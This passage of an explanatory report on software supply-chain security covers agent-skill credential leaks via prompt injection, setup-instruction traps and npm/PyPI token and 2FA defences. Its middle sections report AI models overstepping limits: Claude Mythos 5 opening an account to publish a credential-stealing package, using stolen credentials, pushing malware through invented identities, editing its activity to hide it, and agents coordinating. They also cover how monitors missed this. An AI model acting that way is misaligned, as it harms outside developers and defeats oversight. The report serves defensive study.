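The AI search also added little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files taken through it, while over 2,000 verified secrets leaked in the attack's first phase. Ordinary code works well for stealing publish tokens because they are usually stored in a few well-known places. An AI search is more useful for finding secrets in unexpected places, and this use may matter more as the tools improve.

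The approval prompts offered no protection here, because malware running under the user's account can turn them off. The agent gave the malware no new access to files, since the malware could already open any file the user could.

The damage continued after the first day. The attacker used the stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public, some of which contained more credentials. When Wiz published its analysis, almost 100 of the leaked npm tokens, over 40%, still worked. Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity* that Nx has since moved to trusted publishing.

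### Credentials that leak through agent skills

A credential can also leak without malware. Many people extend their agents with skills, which are folders of written instructions for the model and scripts it can run. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills, a random tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP.

The researchers first searched the skills' text and code for risky handling of credentials, which left 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate in Claude Code with fake credentials, three times under ordinary conditions and three times with an injected instruction in the content the skill processed. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously.

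In the sample, 520 skills (3.1%) had confirmed credential leaks, of which 83 were deliberate and 437 were due to carelessness. Of the careless skills, 237 leaked through prompt injection. These mostly worked safely under ordinary conditions but exposed a credential when they processed the injected text.

The most common mistake was printing a credential while debugging, with 1,007 of the 1,371 careless faults. This is fairly harmless on a developer's own screen, but an agent's software captures whatever a script prints and adds it to the text the model is working with. An attacker can then ask for the credential through an instruction injected later.

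Suppose Ines uses a skill that prints all environment variables when something goes wrong. If a publish token is among them, it enters the model's context. Instructions in a malicious web page or issue could then lead the agent to include the token in a public comment.

The study counts a credential as leaked once it reaches the model, even if nobody outside sees it. Its finding that 89.6% of the affected skills were exploitable in normal use relies on this definition. In 394 of the 520 skills the credential appeared in printed output, while only 68 sent credentials to an attacker's server, so most cases were exposures that an attacker could use rather than thefts. The study covers credentials of every kind, from database passwords to cloud keys, and has no separate figure for publish tokens.

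The owner of an exposed credential has to revoke it, because deleting it from the code can leave it in other copies. After Chen and colleagues reported the problem, developers removed credentials from 107 repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies. Cline also made its mistake at the revocation step.

### Setup instructions that lead to the wrong package

An outsider can also get code onto a developer's machine by changing a project's documentation. Developers often ask an agent to set up a project they have just downloaded, and the agent reads the instructions and installs what they list. If they list a malicious package, it can then look for publish tokens in the developer's environment.

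Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested this with 12 traps hidden in otherwise normal Python projects. They used nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands. The harnesses were Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor. They asked each agent to install the dependencies and check that the project worked. An agent passed only if it avoided or flagged the trap before installing anything, since a later warning is too late if the package has already run its code.

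| Trap | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a popular package | At least 29 of 30 for every combination |
| Plausible variant, such as "azurecore" for "azure-core" | From 2 of 30 to 30 of 30 |
| Untrusted package server at a local address | 10 of 10 for one combination, 0 to 3 of 10 for the rest |
| Untrusted package server on the public internet | 10 of 10 for three combinations, 0 of 10 for the rest |
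| Package version with a known security flaw | None, for any combination |
| Error message recommending an unrelated package | All, for every combination |

The agents were good at noticing wrong names but poor at questioning where a package came from. Bagmar and Saraf suggest this reflects the models' training data, where security warnings often mention misspelled packages, while installing from an additional server is routine in many companies.

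Whether a model caught the server also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the local server in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. With the server on the public internet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in none of ten runs in Claude Code and all ten in Copilot CLI. Neither harness was safer overall, so a maintainer can't assume that a model that does well in one tool will do well in another.

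Telling agents to be careful helped only with the specific danger mentioned. In Codex, detailed advice to examine package sources raised detection of a hidden server from 0% to 93%, but the agents still installed a version with a known flaw every time. In a small test with Sonnet, a separate instruction to check versions raised detection from two runs in ten to all ten. The models evidently had the relevant knowledge but usually didn't use it unless prompted.

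Bagmar and Saraf therefore built a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model. Their program, about 400 lines long, intercepts Python's usual install command in Claude Code. It examines the package's name, age and source, looks up known security flaws, and blocks the installation if any check fails. It caught 10 of the 11 traps it was designed for. Every model had caught the one it missed, the error message. The program let that one through because the package the message recommended was a real one on PyPI and nothing about it looked wrong.

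The name and source checks wrongly flagged only five of the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages, because their names closely resemble those of other packages. A team could approve those five once and keep the checks on.

The check scored 10 out of 11, but it would probably do worse against a real attacker, because Bagmar and Saraf tested it on the same traps they had built it to catch, and nobody was trying to get around it. It also misses installation commands that don't name packages, such as `uv sync` in the Python tool uv.

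A similar check for npm might have interrupted the Cline attack at its first step, because the attacker used the injected title to tell Claude to install a package from outside the npm registry. But Cline's sorting agent could run any shell command, so the attacker could have told it to do something other than install a package.

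## What happened when an agent decided to publish a package itself?

On July 18, 2026, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a package called mlflow-ui from a new PyPI account while working on a hacking exercise. The package contained code to steal credentials from machines that installed it. Nobody had asked the agent to release anything, and it had no PyPI account or publish token when it started.

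Anthropic discovered the upload on July 24, while searching about 141,000 test runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet by mistake. Six days later, it disclosed this incident and two others in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It published a much longer assessment in September.

### A hacking exercise on the real internet

The exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, a common test of hacking skill in which the player breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of data. Irregular, which builds such tests for Anthropic, had invented a company for Mythos 5 to attack. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access but didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic ran the model without its cyber safeguards, the filters that block hacking in released models, to measure what the model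 could do.

A misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the real internet, which Mythos 5 reached on its 30th action. It found a document with instructions for the fictional company's developers to install a Python package from PyPI, but no package of that name existed. Mythos 5 decided to publish one, expecting the target machine to install it and run its code.

The agent needed a PyPI account to publish the package. That required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. The agent looked for a free number, then for money to buy one, trying credentials for online payment processors and searching for cryptocurrency. None of this worked. It eventually found a free disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened an account and published the package at around action 1,400. Getting that far took about 1,300 of the session's 1,881 actions.

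The agent published three versions, and 15 outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials to the agent, which used them to get into the vendor's live database. The agent was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

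### How quickly PyPI acted

Reports differ on how long the package was available. Anthropic wrote in July that it had been available for about an hour. In September the company wrote that PyPI had removed the package after about 90 minutes, and a day later it corrected this to less than an hour. In *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) found from PyPI's public log that the package went into quarantine within 18 minutes.

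The figures probably describe PyPI first quarantining the package, which stops people from installing it while administrators decide what to do with it, and then removing it. If so, nobody could install mlflow-ui after about 18 minutes, and PyPI deleted it within the hour. npm took much longer to withdraw the infected keyv. A new package from a new account may attract suspicion sooner than a new version of a trusted package.

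It's less clear who noticed the package. Anthropic says PyPI's own security systems removed it automatically, but Hakan wrote for the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* about a person in Vienna who stopped it. Both accounts could be true, since PyPI relies partly on reports from outside researchers.

Hakan counted 19 downloads through pip, Python's usual installer, on the day of the upload. These could have come from 15 systems, because one system can download several versions. Hakan also points out that mlflow, a popular package with a similar name, had 778,243 downloads that day, and that thousands of people would have lost credentials if even 1% had installed the malicious package instead. That comparison seems too pessimistic, because somebody who wants mlflow has no reason to type "mlflow-ui" unless a document or an AI model suggests it.

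### Publishing without anyone's credentials

A package's safeguards control who can release new versions of it. Even if Ines protected quillcount with a narrow token, trusted publishing and an approval step for every release, an agent could still open its own account and publish a package called quillcount-tools. PyPI requires two-factor login, but each account's owner sets up the second factor, and in this case the agent was the owner.

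A new package has no users, which limits the damage. To reach anyone, it needs a name that people or programs already try to install. Mythos 5 found such a name in a document. Real projects can also name unpublished packages in their documentation. If quillcount's setup guide mentions a package that Ines planned but never published, anyone can claim the name and supply code to everyone who follows the guide. Ines can prevent this by removing the mention or registering the name first. A one-day waiting period for new packages would also have blocked mlflow-ui.

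PyPI's sign-up checks delayed the agent considerably, but only because it had no identity of its own. An agent on Ines's laptop may have access to Ines's email, and could use it to open an account in a few minutes. The checks also don't apply if the agent uses Ines's existing account.

A single copy of Mythos 5 did everything, and its package collected credentials without spreading to other packages, so the incident was not a worm. But the model used a stolen credential to get into another organisation's systems without anyone telling it to. If that credential had allowed it to publish a popular package, it would have had a much better way to reach other machines than an unknown package.

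### Why the model carried on

Anthropic has published the session's transcript, which includes the reasoning Mythos 5 wrote as it worked. At action 81, the model noted that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups resembled the real internet. In its next step, it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "not okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic, it did so because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the websites' security certificates and because the systems' calendars showed the year 2026. The authorities were genuine and the date was correct.

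The model never reconsidered. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

In July, Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning and described the incident as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after testing whether the model's stated belief explained its behaviour.

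First, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each command result from the original session, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to be real. In the original session, the model clearly recognised evidence of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. For 72% it described the result as part of the simulation, and for the other 27% it didn't address whether the result was real.

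This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question that nobody asked the original model during the session. The original model also had a legitimate reason for doubt, because it had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

Another test is harder to explain that way. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. The instructions hadn't changed, and the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

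Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't see. When it acknowledged possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it usually took that back. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of those cases.

Anthropic then edited the transcript at important moments and let the model continue from there.

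| Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger hints that the internet was real | At the point of deciding to publish, the model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45% |
| A plain statement that the server was on the public internet and was not a replica | The model never continued with its original upload route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload |
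| A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before the next action | The model stopped in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | The model stopped in 40% of replays |
| No reminder | The model never stopped |

The model could evidently recognise a real system and stop, but a hint that left any room for doubt wasn't enough to make it stop. An instruction also became much less effective after only three more steps of the model's own work. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started it.

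This is a problem for a maintainer who relies on a rule such as "never publish anything" given at the start of a session that lasts hundreds of steps. The exact percentages may not apply to such a session, because the replays began in the middle of a hacking exercise, after the model had already gone out of bounds. Anthropic also used other AI models to judge most of the results.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with tools that translate it into words. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, the tools' output contained signs that the model represented the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, because the output of such tools can include made-up explanations.

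Claude Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of warning. In another of the incidents, it attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It identified the company as real but assumed the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. In replays, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. Evidence that the business was real made almost no difference, but a notice on the site forbidding access reduced the figure to about 23%, and a direct prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero.

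*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic now asks outside testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). A description may be false, as it was here, and the model then has no rule to follow.

### A possible cause in training

Anthropic found no single cause for the behaviour, but it regrets one of its decisions. It had prepared training exercises with impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. Anthropic released the version trained without them because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy.

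Anthropic now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued the training with more of these exercises. It then scored the model for biased reasoning in simulated tests, from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The new copy averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The difference is substantial, but a model that reasons more fairly in simulations won't necessarily do so on a real server.

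### A maintainer who refused malicious code

A week after the PyPI upload, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an existing open-source project. This happened between July 25 and 28, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards to see what they could do with the resources of a human attacker.

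Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in one of 35 runs.

*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the worst case began when faulty instructions ruled out the intended solution, which made the challenge very hard or impossible for Mythos 5 to solve within the rules. The model noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub and looked for the project that machine might be downloading. It settled on one whose developers had nothing to do with the test.

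The agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks using Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from. It then submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code, containing malicious code. According to AISI, it had researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the change. When somebody publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

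The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed the Tor traffic on July 28 and shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it considers several cases close calls because the outcome depended on people being alert.

This attack relied on someone else's permission to publish, so a careful maintainer could stop it. If the maintainer had accepted the change, the project's next regular release could have delivered the malicious code to users. An approval step would then have helped only if the approver noticed what the reviewer had missed.

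The agents in AISI's tests also tried to hide what they had done and helped each other, neither of which Anthropic found in its own incidents. One agent left public messages on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Agents also planted text meant to instruct other people's AI coding tools. None of this text copied itself from agent to agent, so it wasn't a worm, but an AI-driven worm would need to plant instructions for other agents in much the same way.

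AISI later recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even when it stated, in answer to a direct question, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

In the PyPI replays, a plain statement that the server was real always stopped the original upload. Järviniemi and colleagues' result suggests that such a statement can't be relied on elsewhere, because a model can know its targets are real and continue anyway.

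### Newer models and the monitors that might have caught it

Anthropic built a simulated challenge in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems and measured how often each model did something severely harmful, such as publishing a malicious package or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

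Several other models had lower rates than either, including Opus 4.6 (21%) and Sonnet 5 (12%). The results therefore show that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, but not that each model improved on the last. The rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because another AI model ran the test and tried to provoke bad behaviour.

The newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in these tests. It's hard to tell how they would behave on a real server that they mistook for a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement may come from better training or from the models noticing that they were being tested.

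Anthropic ran several monitors over the transcript of the PyPI incident. The filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have ended the session almost immediately because the instructions openly described a hacking exercise. Even without the instructions, the filters flagged over 40% of the model's steps. A new monitor for test environments, which blocks a suspicious action before it runs and alerts a person, also reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

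Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one, would have denied 66% of the actions. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a denial by trying something similar, and auto mode blocked it again. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do, so Anthropic thinks the attack would have been very unlikely to continue unnoticed.

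A fourth monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Anyone using one AI model to check another should also try leaving out the reasoning.

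These monitors mainly check for attacks and escapes. To stop an agent from releasing harmless code with Ines's own token, a monitor would have to detect that Ines hadn't authorised the release.

### How likely is this in ordinary use?

Anthropic believes Claude is unlikely to behave this way without being told to carry out a cyberattack, and notes that its released models have safeguards that were missing here. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

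A search of about 481 million transcripts gives this view some support. After the first disclosures, Anthropic scanned them for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found four incidents in total, including the three it had already disclosed, and no others as severe. But the transcripts came largely from tests, training and internal work, and many of those runs presumably had no way to reach the internet. In AISI's tests, where every model had internet access, about one in five Mythos 5 runs went beyond the limits set for them.

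The behaviour also seems to occur outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave its models software engineering, data and server administration tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none, so this problem seems easier to fix than the behaviour in the hacking challenge.

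Anthropic doesn't know how often real users give their agents impossible tasks or leave the limits unclear, but both are familiar in software work. Suppose Ines asks an agent to fix a build that fails because a dependency doesn't exist on PyPI. The agent could make the error go away by publishing a package under the missing name. The code would probably be harmless, but the agent would have released software to the public without asking.

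In August, Anthropic acknowledged that partners with access to Mythos 5 run it without cyber safeguards, and said it was preparing rules for them. Anthropic's pre-release checks also did not indicate a problem this severe, which is a reason to be cautious about its estimate of the remaining risk.

Most of what is known about the PyPI incident comes from Anthropic, which made the model. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to further transcripts and to employees. AISI also planned to have METR review AISI's own incident. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers had received the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as employees. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to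 have published its findings on either incident.

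## What do short-lived tokens and two-factor login limit?

An agent on Ines's laptop doesn't need to open its own account, because a publish token may already be there. The agent's power to use that token depends on the token's scope (the packages and actions it covers) and lifetime (how long the registry accepts it). The registry can also require a second factor from whoever publishes. GitHub has tightened npm's rules on all three since September 2025.

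### What a narrower token protects

If Ines replaces one token that can publish thirty packages with thirty narrow ones, and stores each one only in its own package's repository settings, one theft reaches one package instead of thirty. The factor k in the model of a worm's spread falls from 30 to 1. Thirty narrow tokens in a single file on the laptop would be no better than one broad token, because the worm would take the whole file.

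A single broad credential can let an attacker publish malicious versions of many packages. In May 2026, attackers gained control of a maintainer account behind @antv, a family of charting packages. Akeyless (2026), a company that sells software for managing secrets, reports that they used one stolen token to release 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in 22 minutes. OpenSourceMalware is less sure how the attackers got in. It lists a phished login and a compromised CI secret as other common routes, but thinks the speed points to a token rather than a person logging in.

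The malware could look up every package the token's owner could publish, according to Socket, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Over 320 NPM Packages Hit by Fresh Mini Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attack*. If the attackers did use one token and it had covered only one package, npm would have rejected the uploads to the other 322.

A token's scope can't separate releases that share a package name, as Cline's nightly and ordinary versions did, but it can restrict what the token's holder does. In September 2026, npm added a token that can queue a new version for a maintainer's approval but can't release it (GitHub, *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation*, 2026).

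A stage-only token is still useful to a thief. GitHub warns that this kind of token can deprecate versions and move labels such as "latest". Someone who stole Ines's token couldn't release new code, but could probably point "latest" at an old version of quillcount with a known security flaw.

A new PyPI project doesn't exist until its first upload, so a maintainer who makes that upload with a token needs one that covers all their projects. They may never replace it with a narrower one.

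### How npm shortened its tokens' lives

After the first Shai-Hulud worm, GitHub announced in September 2025 that npm would soon allow only three ways to publish: from a maintainer's own machine with two-factor authentication, with a granular token that lasts seven days, or through trusted publishing.

GitHub adopted a looser rule a few weeks later. New tokens with write access expire after seven days by default, but their creator can choose up to 90 days, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). The default had previously been 30 days, with no maximum. heise online's *After major attack* reports that the change began on October 13, 2025.

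Automated releases probably explain the difference. *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan* (Gooding, 2025) reports that maintainers supported the September plan but worried about its effect on CI and the work of managing tokens. Ines would have to replace the token in quillcount's CI settings 52 times a year with a seven-day limit, compared with four or five times with a 90-day limit.

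In November, GitHub set existing granular tokens with write access to expire by February 3, 2026, according to its *npm security update* (2025). Classic tokens, an older kind that gave broad access to the whole account, stopped working on December 9, 2025, about three weeks later than planned. On the same day, GitHub changed `npm login` to start the two-hour session instead of leaving a long-lived token on the laptop.

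### What expiry does to a stolen token

A seven-day expiry could have prevented the Cline release. The thief used the token on February 17, 2026, eight days after Cline tried and failed to revoke it. A seven-day token that existed on February 9 would have expired by February 16. A 90-day token, at a random point in its life, has about a 91% chance (82 days in 90) of still working eight days later. Whoever created Cline's token must have chosen a longer life than the seven-day default.

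However, a shorter limit might only have made the thief hurry, and the thief could perhaps have used the token to create a new one. Until July 31, 2026, anyone with a leaked bypass-2FA token could use it to create new tokens and add maintainers to a package, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). A thief could therefore keep access long after the stolen token expired. Both actions now require an interactive 2FA check, which makes the expiry date a much stronger limit.

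Expiry does far less against a worm. ChainDrop infected its first new package three minutes after the attacker released keyv. The Hacker News (2026) makes the same point about npm's short-lived credentials, noting that uploading malware takes only minutes. A credential's lifetime affects a worm's spread only by changing c, the share of machines that hold a working credential when the worm arrives.

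Shorter token lifetimes still greatly reduce exposure for some maintainers. If Ines releases quillcount every 90 days and creates a new token each time, her laptop holds a valid token about 8% of the time with seven-day tokens and all of the time with 90-day tokens. A project that publishes every night, as Cline did, does not get this benefit, because its CI server needs a valid token every night whatever the limit is.

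In response to the @antv attack, GitHub invalidated all the tokens that could write packages and bypass 2FA, 61,274 in total, according to Microsoft (2026). The 90-day limit already applied, so if these tokens were all still valid, maintainers had created them since about mid-February.

If each token was set to last the full 90 days, users created about 680 a day. If they created seven-day tokens at the same rate, only about 4,800 would be valid at any time. The real number would be higher, because many of these tokens presumably served release workflows, and the workflows' owners would have to replace each token when it expired.

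ChainDrop arrived eleven weeks after the mass revocation, and its main way of publishing needed this kind of token. If Microsoft is right that GitHub had revoked all such tokens, every one that ChainDrop used was less than eleven weeks old and within npm's limit.

### Tokens that skip the second factor

Before October 2020, an npm user with 2FA had to enter a one-time code for every release, even when publishing with a token. GitHub (2020) then introduced automation tokens, which let CI publish without a code. Tokens with a bypass-2FA option replaced them in November 2025, and the option is off by default.

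Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* reports that the worm of that name, which was also used in the @antv attack, searched specifically for npm tokens that bypass 2FA.

Maintainers can already close this route for a single package. npm's package settings include an option to require 2FA and disallow tokens, which blocks publishing with any granular token, including one that bypasses 2FA. The default setting allows these tokens. Ines could turn on the stricter setting for quillcount, but a workflow that publishes with a stored token would stop working.

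From about January 2027, a similar limit will apply to every package, because tokens that bypass two-factor login will no longer be able to publish directly. Until September 30, 2026, even projects that had moved to trusted publishing often needed a stored token to move labels such as "latest" after a release or a rollback, according to GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026). They can now move these labels without one.

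PyPI has required 2FA on every account since January 2024, but the rule covers logging in and managing projects. Uploading with any PyPI API token triggers no 2FA prompt, as with a bypass-2FA token. PyPI's tokens have traditionally stayed valid until revoked. The 2FA rule therefore doesn't stop an agent that can read Ines's .pypirc file from publishing with the token in it.

### Six-digit codes and security keys

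npm users have had two main kinds of second factor. The older is the six-digit code that changes every 30 seconds, known as TOTP (time-based one-time password). When Ines sets it up, the registry and Ines's authenticator app both store the same secret, K. Each then computes the code in the same way:

code = truncate(HMAC(K, ⌊t / 30⌋)) mod 1,000,000

Here t is the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and ⌊t / 30⌋ is t divided by 30 and rounded down, so it goes up by one every 30 seconds. HMAC is a function that mixes the secret K with this number to give a result that nobody can predict without K. The last steps shorten the result to six digits.

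Software can do this calculation without a phone or a person. Some developers keep K in a password manager or a small program on the same laptop they publish from, and any software that can read K there can produce valid codes. After attackers took over the laptop of the lead maintainer of axios in March 2026, commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News pointed out that 2FA offers no protection against such a takeover if K or the recovery codes are on the machine.

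One-time codes are also easy to phish. In September 2025, an attacker tricked a maintainer of chalk, a popular package for colouring terminal text, into giving away a login and a one-time code, according to The Hacker News. A fake website can pass such a code to the real npm within seconds, as ApostropheCMS's *npm cheat sheet* explains.

The newer kind uses WebAuthn, a standard for logging in with a hardware security key, a fingerprint or face reader, or a passkey (the same kind of credential stored on a phone or computer). The device creates two linked keys, keeps the private one and gives npm the public one. To request confirmation, npm sends a random number. The browser adds the requesting website's address, the device signs the result with the private key, and npm checks the signature with the public one. A fake website has a different address, so it can't get a signature that npm would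 accept.

npm stopped accepting new TOTP setups in October 2025 for this reason, though existing ones continued to work for the time being. Phishing resistance and the presence of a person are separate properties, however. Many hardware keys sign only after somebody touches them, which software on the laptop can't do. A passkey in a password manager may need a fingerprint each time, or only an unlocked manager, depending on the product and its settings.

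| Second factor | Can a phishing site use it? | What an agent on the laptop can do without Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Code from a separate phone | Yes, for a short time | Nothing, unless Ines types the code in |
| Code from a program on the laptop | Yes, for a short time | Produce codes, if it can read the secret |
| Recovery code saved on the laptop | Yes, once | Use it once |
| Hardware key that needs a touch | No | Request a touch and wait |
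| Passkey in a password manager | No | Depends on what the manager asks for |

Recovery codes replace a lost second factor and are easy to overlook when thinking about agents. npm's *Configuring two-factor authentication* tells users to copy these codes to their computer or another safe place, preferably a password manager. If the codes are in a plain text file, any program that can read it can use them to get past even a hardware key.

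npm has since made them less useful to a thief. In June 2026 it began to make high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after somebody uses a recovery code or changes the email address, according to GitHub. It extended the hold for recovery codes to all accounts in September. The hold works just as well against an agent, and gives the maintainer three days to notice.

### An agent inside a logged-in session

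Ines often logs in to npm and then works with an agent in the same terminal. The agent shares her session, but if it runs `npm publish`, npm still requires the second factor. With a hardware key, the command waits until somebody touches the key.

Since 2022, npm has offered an option to skip new 2FA prompts for five minutes after a check, for releases from the same internet address with the same access token, according to GitHub's *General Availability of improved 2FA experience in npm* (2022). An agent on Ines's laptop has both the address and the token. If the option still works with the newer two-hour sessions, the agent could publish anything Ines can during those five minutes, which is enough time for about 145 releases at the speed of the @antv attack.

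The browser may be a weaker point than the terminal. After the axios attack, a user named corneliusroemer complained in *Require 2FA confirmation to change email, issue token, alter 2FA methods* that anyone in a logged-in npm session could remove 2FA, issue tokens and view the recovery codes without a new check. The restrictions of July 2026 apply only to granular tokens, so they may not have changed this. An agent that can operate Ines's browser and create a bypass-2FA token there no longer needs Ines's key.

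npm's prompts also don't cover the other route to a release, a push to GitHub that starts the release workflow. GitHub asks for a second factor when Ines logs in, but normally not at each `git push`. Ines could require a touch for each push by using an SSH key that a hardware device holds, though this quickly becomes tiresome if the agent pushes twenty times a day.

### Does mandatory 2FA stop an agent?

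Akeyless claims that "no script, stolen token, or remote attacker can satisfy" npm's new 2FA check. GitHub similarly calls the approval of a queued release "human 2FA approval", as if a correct second factor proved that a person was there.

The claim is right about stolen tokens. Unless npm exempts a token from 2FA, it can't be used to publish without the second factor, so a worm that finds one can't use it to spread. This is the main benefit of npm's changes, and it applies equally to an agent that finds the token in a file.

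A script can pass two-factor login if the second factor is a TOTP code whose secret the script can read. Remote attackers can also pass it by tricking a maintainer into giving them a code. The lead maintainer of axios had 2FA turned on, but installed a remote-control program that attackers presented as a missing component for a video meeting. The attackers could then get past any authentication that relied on software on the machine, according to Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*. They published two malicious versions of axios, which stayed available for about three hours.

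Accounts differ on which credential the attackers used. United Nations University blames a long-lived access token, while corneliusroemer blames what a logged-in session was allowed to do. If the attackers had a token that bypassed 2FA, a hardware key would not have stopped them. If they instead computed a TOTP code, a key that needs a touch would probably have stopped them, or at least forced them to trick the maintainer again.

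The case is a useful guide to what an agent could do, because an agent that runs without restrictions under Ines's account has much the same access as that remote-control program. But Ines chose to use the agent and expects it to run commands, so a prompt for a touch that appears while it is working may look routine.

Touching a hardware security key shows that someone was present, but not that they understood the request. The key signs a random number and a web address, not the name or contents of a package, and most keys have no screen to show what is being approved. If a developer is logging in to publish one package while a coding agent tries to publish another, the developer may confirm the wrong request.

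Mandatory 2FA also does little to stop an agent that owns the account, as Claude Mythos 5 did on PyPI. Whoever opens an account receives the TOTP secret, and a short program can generate login codes from it. Requiring WebAuthn might not help either, because browser makers supply software that imitates a security key for testing login pages. An agent could probably register such an imitation unless the registry required proof that the key was a physical device.

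Two-factor login can stop an agent from publishing with Ines's account if the agent can't reach a token that skips 2FA, either on the laptop or through a workflow it can start. The second factor also has to be a device that needs a touch, and the recovery codes have to be somewhere else. Ines also has to refuse any prompt that doesn't match a release Ines has just started.

Ines can meet these conditions on a laptop in an afternoon, mostly by deleting old tokens and changing the package's settings. They still don't protect against code that the agent has already changed, which Ines would release by touching the key.

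## How does trusted publishing work, and what does it keep from an agent?

With trusted publishing, Ines could delete every publish token stored on the laptop and in quillcount's CI settings, because the registry would accept other proof that a release came from the quillcount project. For each release, the CI service certifies which job is running, and the registry gives that job short-lived permission to publish.

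PyPI launched trusted publishing on April 20, 2023, according to its post *Introducing 'Trusted Publishers'* (2023). npm made it generally available on July 31, 2025. Both registries use OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service issue signed, short-lived statements of identity that another service can check.

### From a registered workflow to a release

Ines first tells npm which workflow to trust. In quillcount's settings on npm's website, she enters the GitHub account, the repository and the file name of the release workflow. She can also name a GitHub environment, which is a set of rules that a job must satisfy before it runs. npm requires her second factor before it saves these settings, and it doesn't accept a bypass-2FA token instead.

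A release then goes through five steps, which Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) and the registries' documentation describe similarly.

1. Ines creates release v1.5.0 on GitHub, which starts the registered workflow.
2. The job that will publish asks GitHub for a signed statement addressed to npm. GitHub issues one only if the workflow file gives the job a permission called `id-token: write`.
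3. The npm program on the CI server sends the statement to the registry, along with the name of the package.
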